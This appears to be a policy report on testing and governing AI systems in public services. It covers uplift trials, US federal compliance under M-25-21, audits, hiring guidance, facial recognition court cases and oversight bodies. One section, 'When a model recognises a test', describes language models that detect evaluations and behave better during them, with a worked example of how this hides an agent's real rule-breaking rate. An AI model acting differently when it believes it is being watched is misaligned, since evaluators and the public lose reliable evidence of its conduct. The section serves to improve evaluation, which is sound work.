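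The percentages amount to about four people with AI against five without, so the trial gives no reason to think that AI made the novices worse. By a rough calculation, the true effect of AI could be anywhere from a nine-percentage-point fall in the success rate to a six-point rise, which would almost double it. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, as someone reading only the test scores might have feared, but weak evidence that they did not help at all.

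Hong and colleagues point to two things that written tests leave out. Laboratory work depends on manual skill that is hard to put into words. Novices may also fail to get an expert answer from a model that could give one, because they do not know what to ask or cannot tell which part of the reply matters. The second problem applies directly to public services, because benchmarks measure how a chatbot answers clear, complete questions, and many claimants are novices in benefits law.

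The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. A newer model might guide a novice better, so the trial's result gives no reassurance about the systems of late 2026. The trial's method will stay useful for longer than its result. In November 2026 NIST asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from AI, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" is short for superintelligence).

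### When a model recognises a test

Some Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. The cars passed in the laboratory, and the deception came to light after researchers measured exhaust on the road. Language models can also behave differently in tests than in use, without anybody having planned it, because they recognise the test. This is called evaluation awareness. A model's training data includes a lot of text about AI testing, and test scenarios often have telltale features, such as a suspiciously convenient opportunity to break a rule.

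Developers and outside researchers have published evidence that AI models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like an evaluation, and in experiments models have told test conversations from real ones far better than chance. When some researchers suppressed a model's internal signs of recognising a test, it misbehaved somewhat more often. Most of this work uses artificial scenarios, and the effect varies between models, so its size in ordinary use is unknown. Reading a model's reasoning is only a partial check, because the model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

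The effect on a test result can be large. Call the share of test cases that the model recognises r, its failure rate in those cases g, and its failure rate in all other cases f. The test will then measure

failure rate in the test = r × g + (1 − r) × f

Suppose an agent that handles claimants' letters breaks a rule in 2% of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the test cases, the measured failure rate will be 0.4% on average. The department would see about two failures in 500 test cases, while 500 real letters would produce about ten. Adding more test cases of the same kind would make the department more confident in the 0.4% figure without bringing it closer to 2%.

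A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most when the model can follow a rule but sometimes does not, as when an agent takes a forbidden shortcut to finish its task. It matters less when the model lacks knowledge, since a chatbot that does not know the deadline for an appeal will probably get it wrong whether or not the question looks like a test. A department can therefore put more trust in a scripted test of what its chatbot knows than in one of whether an agent follows rules.

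Using real material is the best way to keep an agent from recognising a test, because it has far fewer clues that it is being tested when it works on real letters in a silent run. Staff can also repeat the measurement after launch. If the agent breaks rules noticeably more often in its first month of use than it did in testing, the test was too easy to recognise or too unlike the work, and the department should distrust the next test until it knows which.

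### What each kind of test can predict

Scripted tests are good at predicting failures that depend only on the system and the question, such as wrong benefit rates or misread forms. They are less reliable when people have to phrase the question or act on the answer, and they can overstate or understate the risk. The biology benchmarks suggested more danger than the laboratory trial found, while the travel planner did almost perfectly on its scripted test but had problems when testers used it.

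Red-teaming is the best guide to deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one method that works. For ordinary mistakes, it shows what to look for but not how often the mistakes will happen.

Tests with volunteers can reveal confusing answers, needless refusals and advice that people misunderstand. They are less likely to reveal what happens when a real payment depends on the answer, or when an officer has 60 cases to finish by Friday. Mistakes that depend on how common a problem is, as with Smart Check and the police cameras, show up only with real cases. Evaluators can see how staff and claimants adapt to a system over months only once it is in use.

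These judgments rest on a handful of comparisons. In a better study, researchers would put a group of systems that public bodies are about to launch through all three of NIST's levels, and record the failure rates each level predicts before launch. Over the following year, they would re-examine a random sample of each system's real cases, then check which level had predicted the failures best.

The study would need more systems than NIST's pilot had. If the true correlation between test scores and failures in use were 0.6, which would make the tests fairly useful, a study of seven systems would miss it about 70% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 20 systems, and detecting a weaker correlation of 0.4 as often would take nearly 50.

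A study of whether tests predict what happens in use would also have to include systems that did badly on the tests. Public bodies drop or repair those before launch, so a study of launched systems would cover only the ones that passed, and the tests would look less predictive than they are. The researchers could run the failed systems on real cases without using their outputs in decisions. They would have to retest any system that a developer repaired after testing, or they would be comparing one version's scores with another version's mistakes.

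The US government may be able to do this. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, agreed with CAISI to test AI models before agencies use them, including "hands-on testing within real federal workflows", according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. A spokesman did not answer when FedScoop asked whether the assessments would be public. The ten-member international network of AI institutes could supply systems from other countries. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first shared guidance on testing in July 2026 and that its members discussed the difficulty of evaluating agents. Most of the extra cost would come after launch, from paying experienced staff to re-examine closed cases.

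## Do legal duties change what agencies do?

Even a test that predicts harm well protects nobody if an agency never runs it or ignores the result. Several governments have therefore made some of the four practices compulsory. People disagree about whether these requirements change how agencies treat the public or only their paperwork.

Supporters of legal duties think that agencies put off work nobody requires. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the American advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, argues in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that without required safeguards, agencies cannot properly check whether some of their riskiest tools work. Sceptics expect officials who have a useful tool and a deadline to fill in the forms and carry on as before, or to decide that the rule does not cover their system.

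A legal duty can lead an agency to stop using an AI system, or to change the system or the way staff use it. The agency can also relabel the system as one the duty doesn't cover and change nothing else. Relabelling isn't always evasion, because some labels are wrong to begin with, but it adds no protection. The best recent evidence comes from the United States, where federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards around their most consequential AI systems or stop using them.

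### What M-25-21 requires

The deadline comes from M-25-21, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) is mostly about adopting AI faster, but it also sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, people's civil rights, safety, or access to jobs, housing or government services.

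An agency therefore has to ask how much is at stake and how much the decision depends on the software. The stakes are clearly high enough for the hypothetical disability tool, but it is harder to say how much the decision depends on it. If officers read every file themselves before refusing a claim, the department could argue that it based the refusal on their reading and not on the tool's mark. Having a human in the process does not settle the matter, because OMB allows a use to count as high-impact with or without human oversight.

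OMB also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, face recognition in public places, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. An official who thinks one of these uses doesn't meet the definition of high-impact must put the reasons in writing for the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. Software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI, so a federal agency could run something like Michigan's MiDAS without any of these safeguards.

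There are seven minimum practices:

| Practice | What it would mean for the disability tool |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test the tool in a way that reflects real claims, and plan how to reduce the risks. If the supplier keeps the model secret, send it test claims and study the results. |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, the benefits compared with the present process, the data, the costs, the effects on privacy and civil rights, and when to reassess. Include comments from a reviewer who did not help to develop the tool, and the signature of the official who accepts the risk. |
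| Monitoring | Check periodically for worse performance, unlawful effects or a change in the kind of claims coming in. |
| Training | Teach officers how to interpret the marks, and assess whether they can. |
| Human oversight | Make somebody accountable, and add a fail-safe where practicable. |
| Appeals | Give claimants a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". |
| Feedback | Let claimants and officers comment, where appropriate, and use what they report. |

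None of the practices sets a maximum error rate. An agency must stop using AI that performs below "an appropriate level" until it fixes the problem, but the agency decides what that level is.

The exemptions are fairly wide. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer approves them, and people can opt out where possible. The chief AI officer can also formally waive a required safeguard for a system. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the practices. It gives the public no rights, so a claimant could not sue just because the department had skipped an assessment. Enforcement depends mainly on OMB, inspectors and publicity.

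M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum from March 2024, which had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. For AI that affects rights, the earlier memorandum also required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, to let them opt out. The Trump administration merged the categories and dropped those two duties, but kept the core practices, including testing, assessment, monitoring, training and appeals. Anex-Ries points out that agencies had therefore been working on these practices for two years by the deadline, which he called "a pretty decent runway even for government agencies".

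### What happened at the deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and the Department of Veterans Affairs published the most. In its inventory, the public list of AI uses that each agency must post, the department filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It withdrew four others, about 4% of the 94 total, either retiring them or moving them back to the pre-deployment stage, where the requirements do not yet apply. The department may have found faults in those four, or it may not have finished the paperwork in time.

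The Department of Labor claimed full compliance and told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. Its new inventory lists only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. The previous inventory gave no risk levels, so outsiders cannot tell which systems the department stopped or whether any of them were high-risk.

NASA also said that it had removed uses that didn't meet the requirements, and that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards. But its inventory showed that the monitoring plan for that use was unfinished and that nobody had completed the independent review.

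The Department of Energy relabelled Microsoft's Copilot assistant and Copilot Studio, a tool for building similar assistants, as not high-impact at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with a records management system. These decisions may well have been right, since a program that drafts emails is seldom a principal basis for a decision, and whoever first labelled it high-impact was probably being cautious. But the Department of Energy did not answer FedScoop's questions.

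| Agency | Stopped or withdrawn | Relabelled | High-impact uses with a practice missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 4 | None reported | None reported |
| Labor | Number not given | None reported | None, according to the department |
| NASA | Number not given | None reported | 1 |
| State | 1 | None reported | 2 |
| Energy | None reported | 2 | None reported |
| EPA | None reported | 1 | 1 |

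Even these few cases are hard to count. A State Department spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing, but its April inventory listed one high-impact use, a pilot a few months earlier, as retired. The pilot might have ended anyway.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no update and did not reply. This is the biggest gap in the results, because Homeland Security and Justice use AI in law enforcement. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their faces against a database. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said this was no excuse because everybody had known the deadline for a year.

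The deadline seems to have stopped a few systems, mostly at one department, and those stops outnumber the relabelled systems that FedScoop found. The inventories don't show how many systems agencies changed. If a field records that a use has an appeals process, the agency might have set up that process in March or decades ago, since OMB lets agencies rely on existing appeals. Measuring change would require comparing how each system worked a year before the deadline with how it worked afterwards.

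The count of relabelled systems is also too low, because it leaves out uses that an agency never labelled high-impact. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration found no high-impact uses. According to Anex-Ries, in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), agencies have often concluded in their latest inventories that a tool is not high-impact if it does not directly make the decision.

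### An audit of the tax agency

The inventories are self-reported, but the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the watchdog for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), checked that agency's claims in a report released in late September 2026. It examined five high-impact AI uses that help the IRS choose which cases to work on. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that two of the five had no documented impact assessment, and that the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21. All five were in use after the deadline.

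Staff told the inspectors that they had checked the quality of their data, but only one of the five uses had documents describing its testing, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. A careful team can do good work and write little of it down, so the missing records don't prove that the models are bad. But records matter here because all five models draw on the same data warehouse, and its internal web page has a warning to staff not to rely on it in place of the source systems for operational decisions. If a model uses that data to pick people for examination, someone should have to explain why the data is good enough.

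Agencies must stop using AI that does not follow the minimum practices. The IRS instead agreed to finish the missing assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. Neither account mentions the IRS switching off any system. The Treasury may be partly to blame, as the IRS unit in charge said in July 2026 that the department had still not given it implementation guidance.

M-25-21 had some effect on the IRS, which introduced an AI governance policy in February 2026 to meet its requirements. On 13 July, the agency adopted standard procedures for checking data, which managers admitted they had not made a priority before. Inspectors were probably already at work by then, and if so, their visit may have prompted the procedures more than the deadline did.

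Outsiders could not have found these gaps from the public inventory, which lists only some of the IRS's AI uses. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025. The IRS could leave 65 of them off the public list because they were too sensitive or were exempt research. The remaining 61 match the number in the Treasury's public inventory, as FedScoop reported. TIGTA gives a total of 225 for December 2025. The difference may reflect rapid growth, a different way of counting or both.

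### The hiring memo

On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal government, sent agencies its own reading of M-25-21. Hiring is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) nevertheless treats four common uses as generally not high-impact:

- drafting job descriptions, announcements and interview questions;
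- helping officials to evaluate applicants, for example by screening and summarising résumés;
- checking a file for missing documents before a job offer;
- analysing completed hiring rounds.

The first, third and fourth are fairly easy to accept, though the interview questions need some care. The dispute is about evaluating applicants. OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the evidence and reaches a conclusion, the decision is based on the official's judgment, not the AI's output. The memo does not change the rule, and if it conflicts with M-25-21, M-25-21 takes precedence.

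OPM's conditions are stricter than its headline conclusion suggests. For screening, the official must review the applicant's whole file, not just the summary, and justify the decision from that file. If the official approves AI results without doing this, or gives written reasons that only repeat the AI's, the use counts as high-impact AI and the seven practices apply. Scores must be traceable to the hiring criteria and the applicant's own answers. Other laws apply either way, including those on veterans' preference and accommodations for disabled applicants.

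Anex-Ries thinks the guidance is broadly a step forward because agencies now have clear instructions. He objects that a tool which assesses and summarises candidates and makes recommendations will strongly influence who gets the job, but an agency need not test it first or monitor it for harm. He adds that the high-impact label only requires safeguards and does not ban a tool, as OPM also says in its memo.

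Another problem with OPM's approach is that the exemption is easiest to justify where the AI tool saves the least time. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and an official needs 15 minutes to read each file, or 100 hours in all. If an AI summary with links to the right pages cuts this to 10 minutes, the official saves about 33 hours and can still honestly claim to have read everything. If the official spends only two minutes on each file, the saving is about 87 hours, but it is hard to believe that the official reviewed each file in full. Officials under pressure to hire quickly have a strong incentive to spend closer to two minutes.

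An agency could check for this by planting errors in some summaries, such as a missing qualification, and counting how many the officials catch. OPM asks agencies to sample the accuracy of the AI's output, which tests the software but not the official's independence. Its template for recording a decision includes a promise to reconsider if audits show that the official's review isn't working as described, and an agency could base such a test on that promise. Michigan's experience with human investigators suggests that agencies should test this.

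OPM also has an interest in the outcome because it runs the government's recruitment systems, including the USAJOBS website, and is adding AI features to them. It tells agencies not to wait for those features before adopting AI.

### Canada and New York City

Under Canada's older duty, departments had published five assessments by the 2022 review and 22 by Kaye's 2024 report. The government's first register of federal AI uses, published in November 2025, listed more than 400 systems.

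Comparing the two numbers directly would understate the departments' compliance, because the register includes research projects and office tools that make no decisions about anybody, and older systems are exempt. If one in ten of the 400 systems needed an assessment, the departments had published about half of the required assessments by 2024. If a quarter did, they had published about a fifth. Nobody outside the government can tell which is closer, because the register and the assessments are separate lists. Departments published only about four or five assessments a year, and the record doesn't show whether any department dropped a system because of its answers to the questionnaire.

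New York City's Local Law 144 covers mostly private employers, but it is one of the few legal duties on AI whose effects outsiders have tried to measure. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to choose among candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although the employer might face a discrimination lawsuit under other laws.

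In a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers in the city. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no report might have no tool, might have a tool that it considers outside the law, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

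In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, published a review of how the city enforces the law. The city's consumer protection department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The auditors also called the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, and about three in four of their calls never reached the responsible department. The city had relied mainly on complaints and received almost none, which isn't surprising, since candidates rejected by an undisclosed tool don't know they have anything to complain about.

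The terms "substantially assist" in New York and "principal basis" in Washington both let the organisation that wants to use a tool decide whether the safeguards apply. In both places, the most useful evidence came from people who checked practice directly. Employers in New York had a stronger reason to avoid the law than federal agencies have to avoid M-25-21, because publishing a bad ratio exposes employers to lawsuits. The federal figures are better so far, but most of them come from the agencies themselves.

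### The burden on agencies

The case against these duties is that they use up money, time and staff that agencies need for their work. In *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, a blog post that accompanied the hiring memo, OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, writes that a personnel officer who tries out AI risks being accused of misusing it, while other parts of the agency get the benefits of faster hiring. Without a clear policy, he writes, many people "freeze", and the applicant waits or takes another job. This is a plausible account of how a badly explained rule can do harm even when nobody breaks or enforces it. Energy's decision to label an office assistant high-impact looks like the sort of caution he means.

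There is little other evidence on delay. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a government target of 80, but OPM's memo does not estimate how much of the 87 days is due to the AI rules, and many other things slow hiring. The memo also does not give the number of tools that agencies delayed or abandoned because of the high-impact label. OPM surveys agencies often and could ask them for this number.

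The cost of complying is also unknown. The IRS unit that oversees the data warehouse spent more than $58 million on AI in the 2024 fiscal year and estimated that it spent over $28 million in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*. Those figures leave out some staff and maintenance costs and don't show spending on safeguards separately. If a proper impact assessment cost $100,000, a generous estimate, five would cost $500,000, or less than 2% of the unit's 2025 spending. Ninety, at Veterans Affairs, would cost $9 million, a noticeable expense. The burden seems to depend heavily on how many uses an agency labels high-impact, so accurate labels matter.

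There is much more evidence about staff. The IRS lost more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025. Drawing on the GAO's audit, FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* (2026) reports that the unit mentioned above lost 63 people who had worked on AI and that the agency moved others to different work. The AI team under the chief technology officer lost half its staff by May 2025 and paused or suspended its support for 10 of its 11 projects because it lacked resources. The procurement office lost more than 40% of its staff, although about 80% of the agency's AI uses involved contracts.

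The staff cuts halted work on ten projects in one IRS office, while FedScoop could count only five systems stopped across the whole government at the April deadline. The GAO attributed the halted work to staffing losses, not the rules. Claims that safeguards slow the adoption of AI therefore need evidence that staff shortages had not already stalled the tools.

Fewer staff can still make the duties harder to meet. Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that the IRS has since hired more than 4,000 people, but its headcount is mostly unchanged. TIGTA considers that headcount consistent with historical levels but notes that the rapid cuts cost the agency many experienced employees, according to Heckman (2026) in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*. Experienced employees are the ones who can write a good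 impact assessment and are most likely to notice, even without one, that a model has started to pick the wrong taxpayers. An agency that plans to replace them with AI has a weaker case for skipping the checks, even though each check takes more of the remaining staff's time.

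## Who should judge a system, and who can stop it?

The Internal Revenue Service wrote the impact assessments for its own models. When inspectors found two missing, it agreed to a new deadline and apparently left the models running. One argument for letting an agency assess its own systems is that its staff know which records are out of date and what happens to somebody they flag, which an outsider might need months to learn. But the same staff usually want the project to succeed, which is why many critics prefer a reviewer with no stake in the result. Others think that neither insiders nor experts should have the last word. They regard how often a system errs as a technical matter, but think elected officials and the people affected should make the political choice of whether the state uses it at all.

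A government can combine all of these. The difficulty comes when the judges disagree, since most of them can only advise.

### Reviewers whom the agency chooses

Canada requires expert review for systems at Levels II to IV. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive, the expert can be an official from another government body, an academic, a researcher from a non-governmental organisation, a contractor or an advisory board that the Secretariat names. At Level IV, any expert from the federal government must come from the National Research Council, Statistics Canada or the Communications Security Establishment, an intelligence agency. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary of it before the system goes into production. It can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

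The review has influence mainly because it is published. If a reviewer wrote that nobody had tested the disability tool on claimants with mental illness, claimants' lawyers could quote the finding in an appeal. But the department chooses the reviewer, may pay them, and can publish a summary instead of the full text. A critical review doesn't block the launch unless the official who approves the system acts on it.

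US federal rules allow a reviewer who is closer still. M-25-21, the memorandum on high-impact AI, requires comments from somebody who did not help to develop the system, but that person can work for the same agency. The agency's chief AI officer sets up the review process and can also waive a required safeguard, after explaining in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. A waiver might help people if, for example, a testing rule kept a rescue tool switched off during a hurricane. But chief AI officers are also responsible for preparing their agencies to use more AI, so they are not neutral about such requests.

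### Homeland Security's waiver

The Department of Homeland Security's revised AI directive took effect in September 2026. It lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on particular uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. The earlier version, issued in January 2025, banned relying on AI output as the sole basis for law enforcement actions or for denying benefits, as Executive Gov reported. It also banned unlawful or improper large-scale tracking of people, and the new directive keeps that ban almost unchanged.

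Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objects that the officer can lift a ban without review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without telling Congress or the public, and without an end date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that a waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy", but she thinks any competent officer could write a justification.

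That condition probably offers some protection for the seven practices in M-25-21, because the White House's limits on waiving them are government-wide policy. It offers less where the department's own bans go further than the law, because no rule outside the directive would then stop the officer.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, awarded a $125 million contract in September for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal or fraudulent behaviour before it happens. An ICE spokesperson said that any AI was subject to governance, documentation and reporting requirements, and that the agency's technology office would check the contractor's use of it against the directive. This does not answer the critics, because that office belongs to the agency that awarded the contract, and the spokesperson did not address the waiver.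 FedScoop reported no case of the officer lifting a ban, though on Bowman's reading nobody would have to announce one. The power would be easier to defend if each waiver expired after a few months and needed a signature from somebody who does not report to the chief AI officer.

### What the court found in Bridges

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, was near South Wales Police's facial recognition cameras in December 2017 and again in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist, so the software would have deleted his image almost at once. A lower court rejected his claim on every point, but the Court of Appeal unanimously accepted three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The police had by then scanned an estimated 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments.

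The judges found that the force had no clear rules about whom it could put on a watchlist or where it could use the cameras. One watchlist category covered people about whom the police wanted intelligence. The force's documents recorded that it had used the cameras at all types of event, from concerts to indoor arenas, but they did not limit where it could use them in future.

The same gap undermined the force's data protection impact assessment. The Court of Appeal thought some criticisms of the assessment were unfair, since it explained how the system worked and discussed the right to private life. But the assessment wrongly concluded that the cameras would respect that right if officers used them as described. The rules left too much to individual officers, so the force had not properly assessed the risk or planned for it. An outside reader might have asked in 2017 whether there was anyone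 the police could not put on the list.

The finding on bias matters most for other public bodies. The public sector equality duty in British law requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. South Wales Police made an initial equality assessment in April 2017 and never followed it up. After Bridges sued, an officer reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. Of the people wrongly flagged, 98.5% were "white north European", as were 98% of those correctly flagged. The officer concluded that he had seen no bias.

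The judges replied that the officer had the wrong statistics. His figures imply that about three of the 208 false alerts involved people from other groups. If those groups made up 0.5% of the crowd, the software was about three times as likely to flag them wrongly as everyone else. If they made up 10%, it was much less likely to. Nobody could tell what their share was, because the force deleted the data of people who didn't trigger an alert, to protect their privacy. The officer's figures also gave some reason to investigate differences between the sexes. Of the alerts for women, 82% were false, compared with 66% for men, although two faces with very generic features accounted for a number of the women's false alerts.

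The police also relied on the fact that an officer checks every match. The judges answered that people also make mistakes in identifying strangers, and that the force could not learn from the check whether its software was biased. The supplier, NEC, would not release details of its training data for commercial reasons. The judges called that understandable, but said that the police could not delegate their duty to a supplier. The fact that the project was a trial did not help the police's case either, since a trial is when a force most needs to find out about bias. Bridges could not have tested the software himself. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, welcomed the judgment as guidance on whether the government or the person affected should have to test for discrimination.

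The judgment was narrower than campaigners sometimes suggest. The judges had no clear evidence that the software was biased. They also held that scanning Bridges was proportionate, because the effect on him was slight and was no greater because thousands of others were scanned too. The only remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, so it could write better rules and continue scanning.

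A later case shows the limits of this kind of review. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after the software matched him to a photograph of his brother. Officers threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. In *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), the High Court upheld the force's current policy, which allows the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. The judges said the merits of the technology were not their concern, and refused to admit expert reports on its effectiveness and geographical reach. The claimants had not brought a challenge under the equality duty. Thompson has said he will appeal.

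### Registers and other public records

Judges see a system only when somebody sues, but journalists, lawyers and auditors can check an AI register, such as a US agency's inventory, at any time. FedScoop, for instance, could check NASA's claim about its safeguards against the agency's own inventory. Smaller records can serve the same purpose. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*, Suffolk's police reported four arrests from three facial recognition operations in August 2026, but two of the arrests came from a deployment in which the software had raised no alerts. The software is therefore unlikely to have led to those two arrests.

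Information rarely changes a system until somebody uses it, as happened with the Metropolitan Police's old rules on facial recognition. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of Big Brother Watch, took legal action over those rules in 2024. The force then reviewed its policy and accepted that parts of it were not "clearly expressed". That September it dropped broad watchlist categories covering victims, people at "risk of harm" and associates of others on the list, according to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over*. The group has an interest in claiming credit, but the High Court also records that the new policy followed a review of the earlier documents. The challengers used the full text of the rules. A register entry describing facial recognition as a way for police to find wanted people would not have revealed that victims could be on the list.

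Public registers of AI systems leave out a lot. The IRS could leave more than half of its active AI uses off its public list. Agencies list the systems they use, so outsiders seldom learn which ones they rejected, or why. Results are often missing too. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the British government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live facial recognition.

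A register can also record that a safeguard exists without showing whether it is any good. In 2019 South Wales Police could truthfully have entered "yes" for both a data protection assessment and an equality assessment, but the Court of Appeal found that the force had met neither duty. A register that linked to the assessments would be far more useful.

### Who has the power to stop a system

In November 2026 the British government announced a law on police facial recognition and an independent watchdog. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that police technology must undergo rigorous independent testing for bias, a requirement that addresses the failure in Bridges six years earlier. The watchdog will advise and scrutinise, and in extreme cases can ask a court for an injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules.

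Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* reports that William Webster, the UK's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, supports the plans but wants to know who will decide whether a particular technology works and is acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. Its workload could be large, since the Information Commissioner's Office recently made 107 recommendations after auditing five police forces.

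| Who judges | What they judge | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewer in Canada | The system and its assessment | Comment, with at least a summary published |
| Independent reviewer in a US agency | The impact assessment | Comment before an official accepts the risk |
| Homeland Security's chief AI officer | Whether a use follows the directive | Waive any requirement |
| Courts in England and Wales | Whether a public body acted lawfully | Declare the use unlawful |
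| Planned UK watchdog | Whether police forces follow the rules | Seek an injunction |
| City council in the US | Whether the city should have the system | Refuse, cancel or set conditions |

Only the council can stop a system that works as intended and breaks no rule. In November 2026 Bath, Maine, voted 8–1 to ban automatic licence plate readers, and Ventura, California, voted 5–2 to end its contract for 23 cameras, as the newsletter Crow's Nest reports in *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026). Bath had no cameras to remove, while San Diego still had to negotiate over its 500.

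A public body that blocks a contract can face a legal challenge. The London mayor's policing office blocked a £50 million contract between the Metropolitan Police and the software company Palantir, which then brought a legal claim that the decision was unlawful. The two sides have settled, according to Law360's *Palantir Ends London Mayor Row Over Blocked £50M Deal*. Agencies can also choose not to use a system, as Merseyside Police have done with facial recognition because of concerns about some 300,000 mugshots.

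### The case for refusing outright

The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many officials decide how to use AI without asking whether they should. Campaigners want governments to reject some uses, though they often ask for less than a permanent ban. Big Brother Watch wants the government to halt the expansion of facial recognition until it has put its promised safeguards in place. LBC's *Thousands of Oxford Street Christmas shoppers could have faces scanned* reports that the human rights group Liberty asked for a pause on permanent cameras in London's Oxford Street. Amnesty International goes further and calls for "black box" systems to be kept out of fraud detection altogether.

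The argument for a ban is that some harms do not shrink as a system improves. If the harm lies in checking the identity of everybody who walks down a street, more accurate cameras only make the checking more efficient. The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces last year, and its latest annual report counts 962 arrests, so very roughly 3,000 people passed the cameras for each arrest. Big Brother Watch regards each of those scans as an intrusion. The Court of Appeal took the view that a very slight impact on each person does not become more serious because many people are affected. Much of the dispute is about whether many slight intrusions add up to a serious one, which better testing cannot settle. The court's view is open to doubt, because checking everybody changes a street in a way that checking one person does not, even if no passer-by notices.

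Supporters of these systems reply that people make mistakes and discriminate too. The police say that last year's scans produced 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Refusing a system also does not make the old process fair. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had already found to be biased.

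This reply is strongest where someone would have to make the decision anyway, as with a benefit claim. It is weaker for street cameras, because police officers never compared three million passers-by with a list of wanted people. Without the cameras, the police would look for suspects in other ways, some of them unfair, but most passers-by would not be checked.

People and software sometimes make a decision together. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, and held him for nearly ten hours after a software search of stored images wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes. According to Biometric Update, Thames Valley Police said that its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest. The force also acknowledged to him in writing that the arrest might have resulted from bias in the technology. A fair test would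 therefore compare officers using the software with officers working without it.

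## Which practices can be required of public bodies, and how

Comparing officers who have the software with officers who don't takes a lot of police time, so a force is unlikely to do it unless someone can require it. A government can impose that requirement through a statute, an executive directive, a purchasing contract, an audit or a budget condition.

### What each route can compel

| Route | What it can compel | Who enforces it |
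|---|---|---|
| Statute | Any of the four practices, from any body within the legislature's reach | Regulators and courts |
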